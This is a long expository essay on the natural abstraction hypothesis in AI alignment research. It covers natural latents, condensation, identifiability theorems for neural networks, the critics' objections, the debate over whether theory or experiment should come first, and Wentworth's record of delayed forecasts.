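1. Start with values for many variables X₁, …, Xₙ, such as the motions of n patches of the gear.
2. Pick one variable, discard its value and draw a new one from its probability distribution given all the others.
3. Repeat this many times.

The redundant information is whatever can still be learned about the starting values from the final values. When one patch's value is replaced, the other patches still determine the gear's speed, so the new value has to fit that speed. A patch's jitter is lost the first time its value is replaced.

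The smallest example has two variables, a coin toss and a written record of it. If the record is always right, either can be redrawn from the other any number of times without changing the result. But if it is wrong 10% of the time, each redraw has a 10% chance of changing the value, and after 100 redraws the values carry almost no information about the original toss.

Wentworth sketched a proof that redundant information includes all the information that can travel far under the Telephone Theorem, for any sequence of layers, so one summary can serve for every notion of "far away". But the argument needs infinitely many variables. With any finite number n of noisy measurements of a stick, for example, the estimated length drifts a little at each round of resampling, and the original length is lost over many more than n rounds. Wentworth wrote that he was ignoring such subtleties in the hope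 that a mathematician would sort them out.

### Natural latents

Natural latents avoid the infinities. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. For two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, a latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Once Λ is known, neither part reveals anything more about the other.
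- **Redundancy:** Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

Real cases usually meet the conditions only approximately. For redundancy, this means that someone who has seen one part has at most a small uncertainty ε about Λ, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and both biases are equally likely. For someone who doesn't know the bias, seeing one head raises the probability that the next toss is a head from 50% to 68%, because it suggests the coin favours heads. Once they know the bias, one toss doesn't help them predict another, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly.

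Redundancy depends on how many tosses each part contains. The simplest way to guess the bias is to take a majority vote.

| Tosses in each part | Majority vote gets the bias wrong | Uncertainty about the bias that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.72 bits |
| 5 | 5.8% | 0.24 bits |
| 25 | 0.04% | 0.0017 bits |

If someone tosses the coin 50 times, either half of the run almost certainly reveals the bias, so the bias is a natural latent to a very good approximation. With two tosses, no good natural latent exists. The bias still explains why the tosses are related, but a single toss doesn't reveal it.

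Other summaries of the 50 tosses contain too much or too little information. The exact number of heads in the first half is enough to explain the relation between the halves, but it can't be determined from the second half. A summary that is always "coin" can be obtained from either half, but it doesn't explain why the two halves tend to have similar proportions of heads.

### Translating between two minds

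Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use the two conditions to ask when one mind can be sure that its concepts have a counterpart in another. Alice and Bob are two ideal reasoners who have each built a model of the same world, possibly with different latents. The proofs need three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to everything they might observe in X₁ and X₂.
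- They agree on how to divide the observations into X₁ and X₂.
- Each of them has latents that fully explain the relation between X₁ and X₂, so both sets of latents meet the mediation condition.

Under these assumptions, if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whatever latents Bob uses. This is because Bob's latent accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Alice's latent can be computed from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's latent must determine it.

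The approximate version follows in a few steps. Write A for Alice's latent, B for Bob's, H for uncertainty and I for mutual information. Then

H(A | B) = I(A; X₁ | B) + H(A | B, X₁)

The last term is at most ε, because X₁ nearly determines A. The term before it is at most I(X₁; X₂ | B) + H(A | X₂). The first part is zero if B explains the relation between X₁ and X₂ perfectly, and the second is at most ε. In that case, someone who knows Bob's latent is uncertain about Alice's by at most 2ε. For the coin with 25 tosses in each half, this bound is about 0.0034 bits. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* also gives an algebraic proof of this kind, whereas Wentworth and Lorell use diagrams.

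They also prove the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ too, and these two requirements are the redundancy condition. *Minimal motivation of natural latents* describes an earlier version of the theory with a weaker guarantee, under which Alice's latent could contain random noise that Bob's doesn't determine.

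If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other, but the theorem doesn't require Bob's latent to be natural. If Bob's latent is the full list of the first 25 tosses, Bob has all the information about the bias but no separate concept of it. The function from Bob's latent to Alice's can also be arbitrarily complicated, like the unlimited decoder that could find "dog" in raw pixels.

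The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is also strong. Daniel C, who has worked on related theories, gives the example of someone who learns that water is H₂O. This changes what the person expects to observe, yet most people would say that the concept of water stayed the same. Similarly, an AI system that knows more physics than any human would make different predictions from people even if it shared their concepts. The theorem can still apply to any pair of observations about which the system and people agree.

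### Gaps that critics found

Chan, Lang and Jenner examined the theory in early 2023, before Wentworth published the mathematics of natural latents. They wrote the first full proof of the Telephone Theorem. They supported the general direction but thought the theory was much less complete than Wentworth's writing suggested. Wentworth accepted most of their criticisms.

The theory measures how much information a variable contains but not how hard that information is to extract. Some functions used in cryptography, for example, are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If f is such a function, and one mind stores x while another stores f(x), both have the same information, but the second can't use it to answer questions about x. Wentworth completely agreed that this is a gap in the theory and said that encoding had been his main topic for the past month. Natural latents haven't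 closed the gap, because Wentworth and Lorell guarantee translation only "in principle" and leave it to the two agents, Alice and Bob, to find out which word refers to which latent.

Encoding also matters for discreteness, the subclaim that minds use speed and temperature rather than arbitrary mixtures of the two. For a gas in a cylinder, temperature and pressure together are a natural latent across distant regions of the gas. So is any pair of mixtures from which one can calculate both, and the two conditions don't favour either pair. But if the gas pushes on a second gas through a piston, the two soon have the same pressure but may keep different temperatures. Pressure alone is then the natural latent across the two gases, whereas if they exchange heat instead, the natural latent is temperature. Discreteness might therefore arise from the many ways systems interact, but the 2025 theorems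 concern one pair of parts at a time and don't establish it.

A second gap is that whether information counts as redundant depends on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles on a line are either both near +10 or both near −10, each with a small, normally distributed error. Either position reveals which side the particles are on, so that information is redundant. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by their midpoint and the difference between their positions. Then only the midpoint reveals the side, and no information is redundant. This is the same kind of change of variables that turned a dog neuron and a car neuron into two mixed ones.

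Wentworth replied that physics provides a strongly preferred way to divide up the world, because things mostly affect what is near them. He argued that it makes no sense to mix the states of five distant places into one variable, and that relabelling the states within each place doesn't affect what the places share. The critics weren't convinced, since physicists often use midpoints or centres of mass, and a series of local changes can add up to one that isn't local. The 2025 proofs don't resolve this, because they assume that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the observations.

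A third gap was the reliance on infinite limits. A gear's speed matters a few metres away but not in another galaxy, so a theory of what survives at infinite distance would leave it out. Soares met the same problem when applying Wentworth's theorem on redundant information to windows. He found an example where the infinite case differed from the limit of the finite cases, and he objected that the world has only finitely many windows. Wentworth told Chan, Lang and Jenner that this too had been a major focus of his recent work. Natural latents have largely closed this gap, because the proofs hold for two finite parts and come with error bounds. The bounds get worse as the number of parts grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations into two large parts, as with the two halves of the coin tosses. This work doesn't answer the critics' further question of whether abstractions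 come in separate levels of scale or shade into one another.

Most seriously, the theorems don't support several of the hypothesis's main claims. After the work on redundant information, Wentworth wrote that abstractability was "basically proven", though he noted that he hadn't yet addressed the dimension of the summary. Chan, Lang and Jenner replied that low dimension is the whole point of the claim. Wentworth conceded that he had been overexcited. He had assumed from experience with physics that deterministic constraints would be few, and he now thought this was arguably false in general.

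Soares found a similar problem with another result, the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which Wentworth hoped would make abstractions easy to compute. It applies to systems in which each variable interacts directly with only a few others. If a short summary of the data contains all the data's information about some underlying quantity, then most of the system has a simple probability distribution, whose logarithm is a weighted sum of a few features. An algorithm could then store the features and weights instead of a huge table of probabilities. Soares objected that the theorem assumes the short summary exists, and so doesn't explain why such summaries are so common. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap. He also told Chan, Lang and Jenner that his proof connecting the theorem to redundant information was wrong, and that he thought there was an 80% chance the connection itself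 was false.

Natural latents help with convergence, one of the unsupported claims, because they show when one mind's concept must be recoverable from another's. But this doesn't show that most systems have natural latents. An exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ obey a deterministic constraint and are otherwise independent. A gas comes close to meeting this condition, but everyday objects are harder to fit. You can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "dog" isn't redundant across atoms. The conditions fit better with larger parts, such as an animal's face, bark and genome, since you can tell from any one of them that it is a dog. For the general properties of dogs, the parts can be large random groups of dogs, because one dog might have three legs but a thousand dogs will show that four is normal. The theory doesn't yet have a general rule for choosing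 suitable parts.

The theorems also don't show that real minds use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell argue for this informally. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains how two parts are related, so a system that has to predict one part from the other with limited capacity should tend to represent it. It is also the largest variable that can be worked out from either part alone, so a system that can't rely on any single input should tend to track it. Soares expects less agreement between minds. If the definition is loose enough to include windows, he thinks there will be a great many natural abstractions, and which ones a mind uses will depend on its design, training and goals. Bosch and colleagues explain in much the same way why networks trained differently have different representations.

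### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, is another attempt to explain why minds would share concepts. According to *Elementary condensation*, the theory's main claim is roughly that there is a right answer to which concepts are in a set of data, and that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on it.

Eisenstat's theory, condensation, judges a way of organizing data by how much text must be retrieved to answer particular questions. Ordinary data compression instead makes the whole file as short as possible, which may leave it unusable until all of it is unpacked. *Condensation*, an introduction to the theory, compares the organized data to a shelf of notebooks at an information desk, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk fetches every notebook with at least one matching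 tag. The measure is the total amount of text fetched, and less is better.

Suppose questions about fluids and questions about animal populations each take 50 pages to answer, and 20 pages of each answer explain the same differential equations.

| Arrangement | Pages fetched for one topic | Pages fetched for both topics |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate notebooks | 50 | 100 |
| One combined notebook | 80 | 80 |
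| One notebook for each topic and one for the shared equations | 50 | 80 |

The three notebooks contain 80 pages in total, the same as the combined one, so compression alone gives no reason to prefer them. But only the three notebooks let someone answer any set of questions with the fewest pages, and they make differential equations a separate concept.

In the mathematical version, latent variables replace the notebooks, and uncertainty in bits replaces the page counts. A condensation is perfect if, for every set of questions, the clerk fetches no more information than the answers contain. Eisenstat proves that if two condensations of the same data are perfect, any concept in one, bundled with all the broader concepts above it, determines the matching bundle in the other, and vice versa. A weaker version of the theorem covers nearly perfect condensations.

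A natural latent is the special case of condensation with one shared notebook and a private notebook for each part. Condensation also allows many overlapping concepts, and broad concepts with narrower ones beneath them, so it better suits a vocabulary that includes "animal", "dog" and "poodle". But a perfect condensation is possible only if each answer reveals every concept that contributes to it, which is as strict as the redundancy condition. Condensation also doesn't remove the problem of choosing variables, because it starts from a given list of questions, and two minds that care about different questions might arrange the same data differently.

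### What an experiment would have to show

The theorems are mathematically proven, so experiments can't refute them. But experiments could show that real systems don't meet the theorems' conditions, or that minds don't use the latents even when the latents exist.

To test abstractability, researchers could divide a simulated system into distant parts and search for a variable that nearly meets both conditions. The subclaim would fail for that system if only a summary almost as large as the parts themselves could account for how they are related. A good first case is the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each tend to point the same way as their neighbours. If the tendency is weak, distant regions are independent and need no summary. If it is strong, most of the magnets point the same way, and that shared direction is the natural latent. A working abstraction thermometer should return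 the direction in the strong case and nothing in the weak one. It would then have to work on systems where physicists don't already know the answer.

To test convergence, researchers could train several networks separately to predict one region of the grid from another, then check whether each has a unit dedicated to the shared direction. Decoding the direction from their activations would be only weak evidence of convergence. If a network predicts as well as possible, each layer that all its information passes through must account for the relation between the two regions, so by the theorem that layer already determines the direction. Wentworth and Lorell's argument about limited capacity suggests also making one layer narrower to see whether the network keeps the natural latent and drops other details.

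Testing human-compatibility requires a more realistic simulation, such as one of a wooden chair, because people have no everyday concept for the direction of a grid of magnets. The position and orientation of any one piece of the chair reveal those of the whole, and given these, the small vibrations of distant pieces are roughly independent. If the thermometer grouped the chair's pieces together without human labels, people could judge whether it had found the chair.

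Tests on simulated furniture can't show whether social concepts are natural in the same sense. Wentworth argues that laws can be, even though people invent them. Many police officers and courts apply the same laws, so an outside observer could learn them from any large group of officials, and couldn't change them by thinking about the officials differently. This argument holds to the extent that people agree. Where they disagree about what is just, an observer can't infer one group's judgements from another's, and only the part of "justice" that the groups share could be a natural latent.

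## Should theory or experiment come first?

Wentworth proposed his experiments in 2021 and then spent most of the next few years on mathematics. Chan, Lang and Jenner doubted that the mathematics should come first. Both sides think the natural abstraction hypothesis is an empirical claim that theorems alone can't settle. They disagree about whether researchers already know enough to design a good test.

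### Wentworth's reasons for starting with theory

Trial and error works only when people can tell whether a change has brought them closer to the goal. *The Plan* (Wentworth, 2021) gives the example of someone who keeps extending the range of gliders, which will never get them to the moon. Wentworth thought AI alignment was in the same position because researchers had no reliable way to tell whether a network has a concept such as "tree", so they could easily spend years improving a number that didn't matter.

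He also distrusted formulas that fit the data without explaining it. His example is modularity, the tendency of organisms and trained networks to consist of fairly separate parts. Researchers could measure modularity in many networks and fit a curve, but the curve would probably fail on networks unlike the ones they had measured. An explanation of why modularity arises would show which conditions it depends on, and so what to expect from new kinds of network.

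This plan included experiments, but on parts and materials rather than the finished product. To build the tallest possible tower, Wentworth would test beams and metals rather than build taller and taller towers. *The Plan − 2023 Version* adds that successful fields of engineering already have a body of theory, such as mechanics or the circuit laws, which lets engineers test parts separately and predict how they will behave together.

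Wentworth's other reason is what he calls the first law of experiment design, "You Are Not Measuring What You Think You ...". In a 2022 essay with that title, he recalls testing changes to a company's sign-up pages. Some changes seemed to make users more likely to continue. He later found that server delays mattered far more than anything on the pages, and that some of the successful changes had worked only by hiding a delay.

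Wentworth's remedy there is to measure many different things. He retells Richard Feynman's story of an experimenter whose rats always found the door where the food had been the time before. The experimenter repainted the doors, masked the smells and covered the corridor, but the rats still found it. They were recognising the sound of the floor, and failed only when he laid the corridor on sand. Wentworth also credits the microscope with more progress on vaccines than the first vaccine trial, and suggests that interpretability tools could be equally important for AI. So the essay is an argument for better instruments as much as for theory. It supports theory only if researchers need one to tell which of their many measurements matter.

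### What the measurements have shown so far

Much work on neural networks supports the worry about measurement. Similarity scores rose with model size even when the representations had nothing in common, and sparse autoencoders trained twice on the same layer learned different features. The colour classifier that worked when stitched into a digit classifier is as clear an example of this problem as the server delays.

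Wentworth's 2023 explanation of polysemantic neurons also holds up well. He thinks neurons look polysemantic because researchers assumed in advance that the neuron is the natural unit, and he expected that choosing directions in activation space instead would be a similar guess. He summarizes this as "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology", where an ontology is a way of dividing the world into things. Researchers have since moved from neurons to dictionaries of directions, and whether "blue square" counts as one feature or two now depends on the size of the dictionary.

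But empirical researchers found these faults themselves, by experiment. They shuffled the inputs, retrained the same autoencoder from a new seed, and ran their methods on networks with random weights. The mathematics they needed was mostly ordinary statistics, and none of it came from a theory of abstraction. Their first measurements were often wrong, but further measurements corrected them, as in the story of the rats.

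Theorists can choose the wrong units too. The 2023 version of *The Plan* warns that inexperienced theorists do so mainly by inventing convenient mathematical definitions, and it gives an example from Wentworth's own work. He used equations for how the bacterium *E. coli* moves towards food to test a simplified way of finding an agent's model of the world inside a physical system. This single test on a real example exposed a fault in the theory. The definition left out constraints, so far too many models fitted it and the answer was extremely unstable.

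The results from fitted curves are closer to what Wentworth feared. When Koepke and colleagues extended the original trend between language ability and similarity to vision models, it partly held for two measures of ability and failed for four others. Nobody had a theory that predicted which measures it should hold for.

In 2024, Wentworth added that findings about today's networks may not matter for tomorrow's. He compared a large reasoning model to a society of simulated speakers. Even if a fact about single next-token predictions remained true of such a model, it might not explain much about what the model does in the world. The evidence on universality addresses only part of this concern. Ognev and colleagues attached a newer model with a different form of attention to their finished dictionary, and its features still corresponded fairly well. This suggests that some findings will carry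 over to future models, but it doesn't show that people will still need those findings.

### The case for starting with experiments

Chan, Lang and Jenner argued in 2023 that interpretability researchers were already making progress on whether networks learn the same features, while Wentworth's project had produced no major test nearly two years after he announced it. They also argued that the theorems didn't bear on the claims most in doubt. The Telephone Theorem, for example, doesn't show that the amount of information that survives over a distance is small. They thought that anyone deciding whether to believe the hypothesis should rely mostly on other evidence.

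They also questioned whether foundations have to come first. Measure theory gives probability a rigorous foundation, but people can do a lot of useful probability without it. They offered this only as a reason for caution. Wentworth's own examples support the same view, since he says the first decent understanding of semiconductors came from failed attempts to build amplifiers.

Having Wentworth supply ideas and others prove and test them could in principle settle the dispute, but the critics concluded that researchers shouldn't count on others to test their ideas. They pointed out that the Telephone Theorem had been public for about a year and a half before they wrote the first full proof themselves.

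Wentworth replied that he was trying to find the right answers quickly, not to build a case that would convince sceptics. He had run some simple checks on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, and he liked the experiments the critics suggested. But he said that, for the details he was still working out, it was hard to know whether an experiment measured the right thing.

That reply is reasonable for discreteness, the subclaim that minds use separate concepts rather than arbitrary mixtures. Sparse autoencoders can't settle that subclaim while the dictionary depends on how researchers train it, and a theory of which units are natural would help. The reply is much less convincing about whether features recur at all. Gurnee and colleagues needed only five GPT-2 models and a rotated baseline to show that a small minority of neurons have close counterparts in the other models, while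 most do not.

### Can a circuit show what an activation means?

Wentworth thought interpretability researchers could turn a network into something like readable code but had no sound way to work out what its variables refer to in the world. Chan, Lang and Jenner replied that the two tasks aren't separate. People usually understand a network's inputs, so researchers can test a guess about what an activation means by tracing how the network transforms those inputs.

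Wentworth answered that a neural network already is a circuit, so if the inputs and the circuit were enough, there would be nothing left to interpret. He thought the approach had worked only for small, simple circuits, such as edge detectors or the sines and cosines in networks that do clock arithmetic. One of the critics agreed that it stops working as circuits grow. That critic suggested that if researchers could first use the theory to pick out a part of the network that is a natural abstraction, a few examples of what activates it might be enough to identify it.

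Wentworth's answer shows that a complete list of weights explains nothing by itself, but the critics meant circuits that a person can follow, such as the one for dog heads in InceptionV1. Its left and right pathways are good evidence that the final neuron detects heads and not a jumble of fur and eyes, so the method works for somewhat more than edge detectors. In large language models, though, even an automatic search for circuits gives different results when researchers repeat it, which supports Wentworth's view of how the method scales.

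### Images or text?

Wentworth also thinks most interpretability researchers study the wrong networks. He cares about patterns in the physical world, such as trees and people, and thinks pixels are much closer to these than words are. Researchers might find a statistical relation between the words "human" and "dog" in a language model, but they would still have to work out what it implies about actual humans and dogs. In an image generator, they have to start with the lower-level patterns that make up a dog, but Wentworth thinks those are worth understanding anyway.

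Other researchers objected when Wentworth made this argument in 2024. One objection was that some of the most basic questions in interpretability are about learning itself, such as when networks divide into modules or how they correct errors in their own activations, and the answers may well be the same for any realistic kind of data. Another was that images are messier than text, because a photograph is a grid of colours that depends on the camera angle and the lighting, while text is already close to the concepts people use. Wentworth replied that the steps from raw data to those concepts are exactly what researchers need to understand.

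Wentworth's argument is stronger for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Language models learn from human text, so their agreement with people is poor evidence that a concept is natural. Vision and language models also seem to agree less about details than about broad categories, so text models can't fully substitute for image models. But image models are imperfect evidence too, because people choose what to photograph, and a photograph reveals little about a concept such as "promise". Models of molecules and materials are closer to the physical world than text or image models, and it was empirical researchers who compared them.

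### Too few examples for a general theory?

A reader who replied to Wentworth's 2025 update to *The Plan* made a different objection, borrowed from the seventeenth-century philosopher of science Francis Bacon. Bacon warned against jumping from a few particular cases to the most general principles, and wanted investigators to work up slowly through narrow principles and then intermediate ones. The reader thought Wentworth and Lorell had gone straight from a few examples to a general theory of abstraction, and that the theory was therefore too simple to be much use.

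The reader's example is that the theory treats a particular object, such as one rigid body, the same way as a kind of thing, such as "tree". Formal semantics, the study of meaning in language, separates the two from the start. Another commenter compared the search for a formula for good concepts to a search for a formula for useful technologies, where success depends on many separate ideas.

Bacon's warning applies to the claim that natural latents capture ordinary human concepts, but not to the proofs, which hold however few examples inspired them. The 2023 version of *The Plan* lists four test cases that Wentworth and Lorell often discuss. All four simulate a rigid object, as connected particles, as a grid of cells, or as versions of these that change over time. Wentworth and Lorell had also coded small tests on the Ising model, on chemical reactions that spread through space, and on the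 Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off. None of these tests includes a category much like a species of tree.

Wentworth and Lorell can handle both objects and kinds by choosing the parts differently, but they still lack a general rule for choosing them. Such a rule would be the sort of middle-level principle that Bacon recommended looking for. The reader had not followed the work closely since the summer of 2024, and the 2025 update mentions some progress on finding clusters.

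### Theorems about networks

Some researchers have combined theory and experiment on the much smaller question of whether two networks that make the same predictions must have related representations. This work belongs to identifiability theory, which studies when a model's observable behaviour determines what is inside it.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a theorem about models that turn an input x into a vector f(x) of M numbers and give each possible output y a vector g(y) of the same length. The probability of an output is

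P(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. Many image classifiers and language models end this way. In GPT-2, f(x) is the representation just before the last linear layer, and y is the next token.

Suppose a second model, with vectors f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities for every input. Then, under a condition explained below,

f(x) = A · f′(x)

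for a single invertible matrix A that works for every x. The proof is short:

1. Take two outputs, y₁ and y₂, and divide their probabilities. The sum cancels, and taking logarithms leaves log [P(y₁ | x) / P(y₂ | x)] = f(x) · (g(y₁) − g(y₂)).
2. Both models give the same value on the left, so f(x) · (g(y₁) − g(y₂)) = f′(x) · (g′(y₁) − g′(y₂)).
3. Do this for M pairs of outputs, and make the differences between their vectors the columns of two matrices, L and L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
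4. If L and L′ are invertible, A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

For example, two classifiers might each have two-dimensional representations and three outputs, "dog", "cat" and "car". If both give a photograph probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the natural logarithms of the ratios to the probability of "car" are ln 6 (about 1.79) for "dog" and ln 3 (about 1.10) for "cat". Each classifier's vector for the photograph must then be a linear transformation of those two numbers, and each classifier uses the same transformation for every photograph.

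The diversity condition requires the matrices in step 4 to be invertible. This takes at least M + 1 outputs whose vectors differ in enough directions. Language models meet the condition easily. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. A classifier with ten classes and 512 dimensions doesn't meet it, because its predictions supply only nine independent ratios. This may partly explain why the networks Kornblith and colleagues studied shared only about ten dimensions in their last layer.

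Real networks never make exactly the same predictions, so Roeder and colleagues tested how closely the theorem's conclusion holds for them. They measured the linear match between networks' representations using the same average correlation as SVCCA, where 1 means a perfect match. In a simulated task with 18 classes, where the networks could in principle represent the right answer exactly, two networks with different starting weights reached an almost perfect match after about 4,000 training steps.

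They then trained networks on small photographs to pick out the bottom patch of an image given the top patch. The match improved with more training, more data and more hidden units (from 64 to 8,192). The bias that Gröger and colleagues later found in the scores of wide layers doesn't explain this result, because the layer being compared always had 64 dimensions.

Finally, they compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last layer, which the theorem covers, matched much better across models than three earlier layers that it doesn't cover. This is only a loose test, since the four models differ in width and in how well they predict text. Still, the theory gave a reason, before the experiment, to look for the best match in the last layer.

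### When nearly equal predictions are not enough

Five years later, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, showed that the conclusion can fail badly when predictions are only nearly equal. They measured the difference between predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(y | x) · log [P(y | x) / P′(y | x)]

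They averaged this over the inputs. It is zero when the predictions are identical, and it gives very little weight to outputs to which both models assign very low probability.

Suppose two classifiers both assign a 99.9% probability to "dog" for the same photograph. One gives "cat" 0.09% and "car" 0.01%, and the other gives the reverse. Their KL divergence is only about 0.0018. But the ratio of the "cat" probability to the "car" probability is 9 for one classifier and 1/9 for the other, and the theorem depends on ratios like these. The two representations can therefore arrange the classes quite differently.

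Nielsen and colleagues turned this into a proof. They constructed a second model from a first by shuffling which output goes with which vector and moving each input's representation so that it kept the same angle to its correct output's vector. They then lengthened the output vectors, which made both models assign higher probability to the correct answers. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average correlation between the representations never rose above 0.001. Two models can therefore get arbitrarily close to a perfect training score and still have unrelated representations.

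They looked for the same effect in image classifiers trained on ten classes. The cluster for trucks lay between those for cars and ships in one training run, and between those for cars and horses in another. The two runs had almost equal test losses, but the average correlation between their representations was only 0.55. This example is weaker than the proof because the representations had just two dimensions, which leaves little room to put ten classes next to all their natural neighbours, and because the KL divergence was about 1.1, so the predictions weren't close.

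Nielsen and colleagues also found a distance between predictions that does guarantee similar representations when it is small enough. It compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so unlikely outputs count too. If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between representations with M dimensions is at most 2Mε. Dissimilarity cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee is useful only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions but about 0.00065 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. The two image classifiers were about 1.55 apart, much too far for the guarantee to be useful.

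In practice, networks may learn more similar representations than the theorems guarantee. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of several widths on a simple simulated task and kept those with more than 90% accuracy. Wider networks made more similar predictions, as measured by the new distance, and had more similar representations, even though the compared layer always had two dimensions. Training seems to steer large networks away from the strange solutions that the proof allows, but the theorems don't explain why.

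These results cover only the final representation and the output vectors. Nielsen and colleagues would need suitable identifiability results for earlier layers before extending their analysis to them. The theorems also leave the matrix A free, so they can't show that two networks have the same individual features, as with the rotated dog and car neurons. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about translation has a related weakness, because it also assumes that two minds make the same predictions. Nielsen and colleagues' result doesn't directly apply to the translation theorem, because the two theorems measure agreement differently, but it is a good reason to check what happens when the minds only nearly agree.

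Identifiability research is useful for deciding the order of work mainly because researchers can test its theory quickly. Roeder and colleagues published a theorem and its first tests in the same paper. They could do this because the theorem is about quantities that researchers can read directly from a trained network, whereas a natural latent depends on the probabilities of a whole physical system.

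### Starting from the world or from the network

Wentworth's programme has moved in this direction. The 2025 update divides it into a "territory-first" and a "mind-first" part. Territory-first work looks for properties of physical systems that make certain abstractions suitable for them, regardless of which mind is observing. The standard example is the gas in a box, and the Telephone Theorem and natural latents belong to this part. Natural latents can also help divide a summary into components, such as the separate wires and transistors of an electronic circuit.

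The theory has other problems besides the gap over encoding. Natural latents may identify pressure and temperature without giving the law that relates them. Researchers also can't yet use these summary variables to generate a realistic example of the details, such as one possible arrangement of the molecules in a small region.

Mind-first work starts by training a network on data from the physical world, preferably images or video, and finding out how the network represents that data. Researchers then repeat this with other designs and datasets and look for what recurs. Wentworth hopes to discover general rules for how networks come to represent patterns in the world, and to use those rules to learn which abstractions the world contains. He considers this part less developed than the other.

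One of the tools he mentions is singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the shape of the landscape of possible weights. A commenter on the update objected that the basic theory describes an ideal learner that considers every setting of the weights, while real training moves step by step from wherever it starts. Real training could almost never find a solution with 1,000 parts that help only once all of them are in place, but it could find one built from small pieces that each lower the loss a little. If so, the abstractions a network learns depend partly on the route training takes, as the 100 copies of BERT also suggest.

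In practice, mind-first work is close to what empirical researchers already do. In their 2026 study of scale, Dravid and colleagues looked for matching neurons in vision models and in language models from four families. Mahner and colleagues compared 162 vision models. Wentworth says most interpretability research isn't relevant to his aim because it doesn't look for general rules of this kind. But mind-first research would need the same comparisons against chance and the same repeated training runs, and it could start from the existing results.

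Starting with experiments also gives up an advantage of the original plan, in which researchers would work out a system's abstractions first and then look for them in networks. If researchers instead define natural abstractions as whatever networks converge on, networks will converge on them by definition, and the quirks of a shared dataset will look like facts about the world. To avoid this, researchers could train networks on simulations of the Ising model, where they already know the abstraction is the shared direction of the magnets, and check whether a proposed rule for reading abstractions out of networks finds it. If the rule failed, they would have no reason to trust it on networks trained on photographs of trees.

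## What should one conclude when predicted experiments keep being delayed?

Wentworth announced his project in April 2021 and planned to spend at least six months on the tools his experiments needed. At the end of 2025 he was still looking for the next piece of theory. A delay like this could mean that the theory is sound but hard to apply, or that it doesn't describe real systems. The reason for each delay helps to distinguish between these explanations.

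### Forecasts and outcomes

Most of the record comes from Wentworth himself. He made the forecasts in the project announcement, in the September 2021 update *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, and in *The Plan* that December. He reported the outcomes in *The Plan − 2022 Update*, in a similar post at the end of 2024, and in *The Plan − 2025 Update*.

| Date | Forecast or plan | Outcome |
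|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Spend at least six months on algorithms that compute the abstractions in a simulated system | New theorems, but no general algorithm |
| September 2021 | "Very close" to a program that takes in a simulation and returns its abstractions | No such program by the end of 2022 |
| December 2021 | Efficient algorithms ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, for engineers to apply to neural networks | "Basically didn't happen"; an attempt on the Game of Life failed, and one on a small image network worked |
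| December 2021 | Alignment research settles on shared questions and methods within about five years | Wentworth had largely given up on this by the end of 2024 |
| Late 2023 to early 2024 | Build an image editor based on natural latents, as quickly as possible | Abandoned after three to four months; later called "a pretty major mistake" |
| 2024 | Apply natural latents to the simulation of fluids | Several weeks of work, with nothing notable by the end of the year |
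| End of 2025 | Find "the next foothold" for the theory | Open, with no date attached |

### Why the algorithms didn't arrive

The first plan relied on linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes. Wentworth could already compute abstractions for these. Most smooth systems are approximately linear within a small enough region, so he hoped to handle harder systems by linear approximation and to move quickly between experiments and theory.

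This plan failed because of chaos. A chaotic system's path leaves any small region, travels a long way and eventually returns close to where it began, and which information survives depends on what happens in between. Studying only the small region shows how fast neighbouring paths separate, but not what information the chaos will eventually erase. Wentworth thinks abstractions are the information that chaos leaves intact, so he couldn't find them with the approximations. He was not entirely surprised, but he had expected to get further before running into this problem.

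He then returned to theory, which he called "glacially slow" and which was also hard to schedule. He worked out the main idea of the Telephone Theorem, dropped it because it seemed to apply only to deterministic relationships, and recognised its use two and a half months later. He also spent a couple of months generalising the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. When he wrote that he was very close to a working program, he still had to prove the general form of the abstractions and find an efficient way to compute them.

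In 2022 he spent much of his time away from research, attending conferences and workshops and training new researchers. He accepted almost every invitation in the first half of the year, which he later considered a mistake. He said that running an experiment and studying the results took a couple of weeks at most, far less than a round of theory, so he spent most of his research time waiting for theory.

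### The Game of Life and the digit networks

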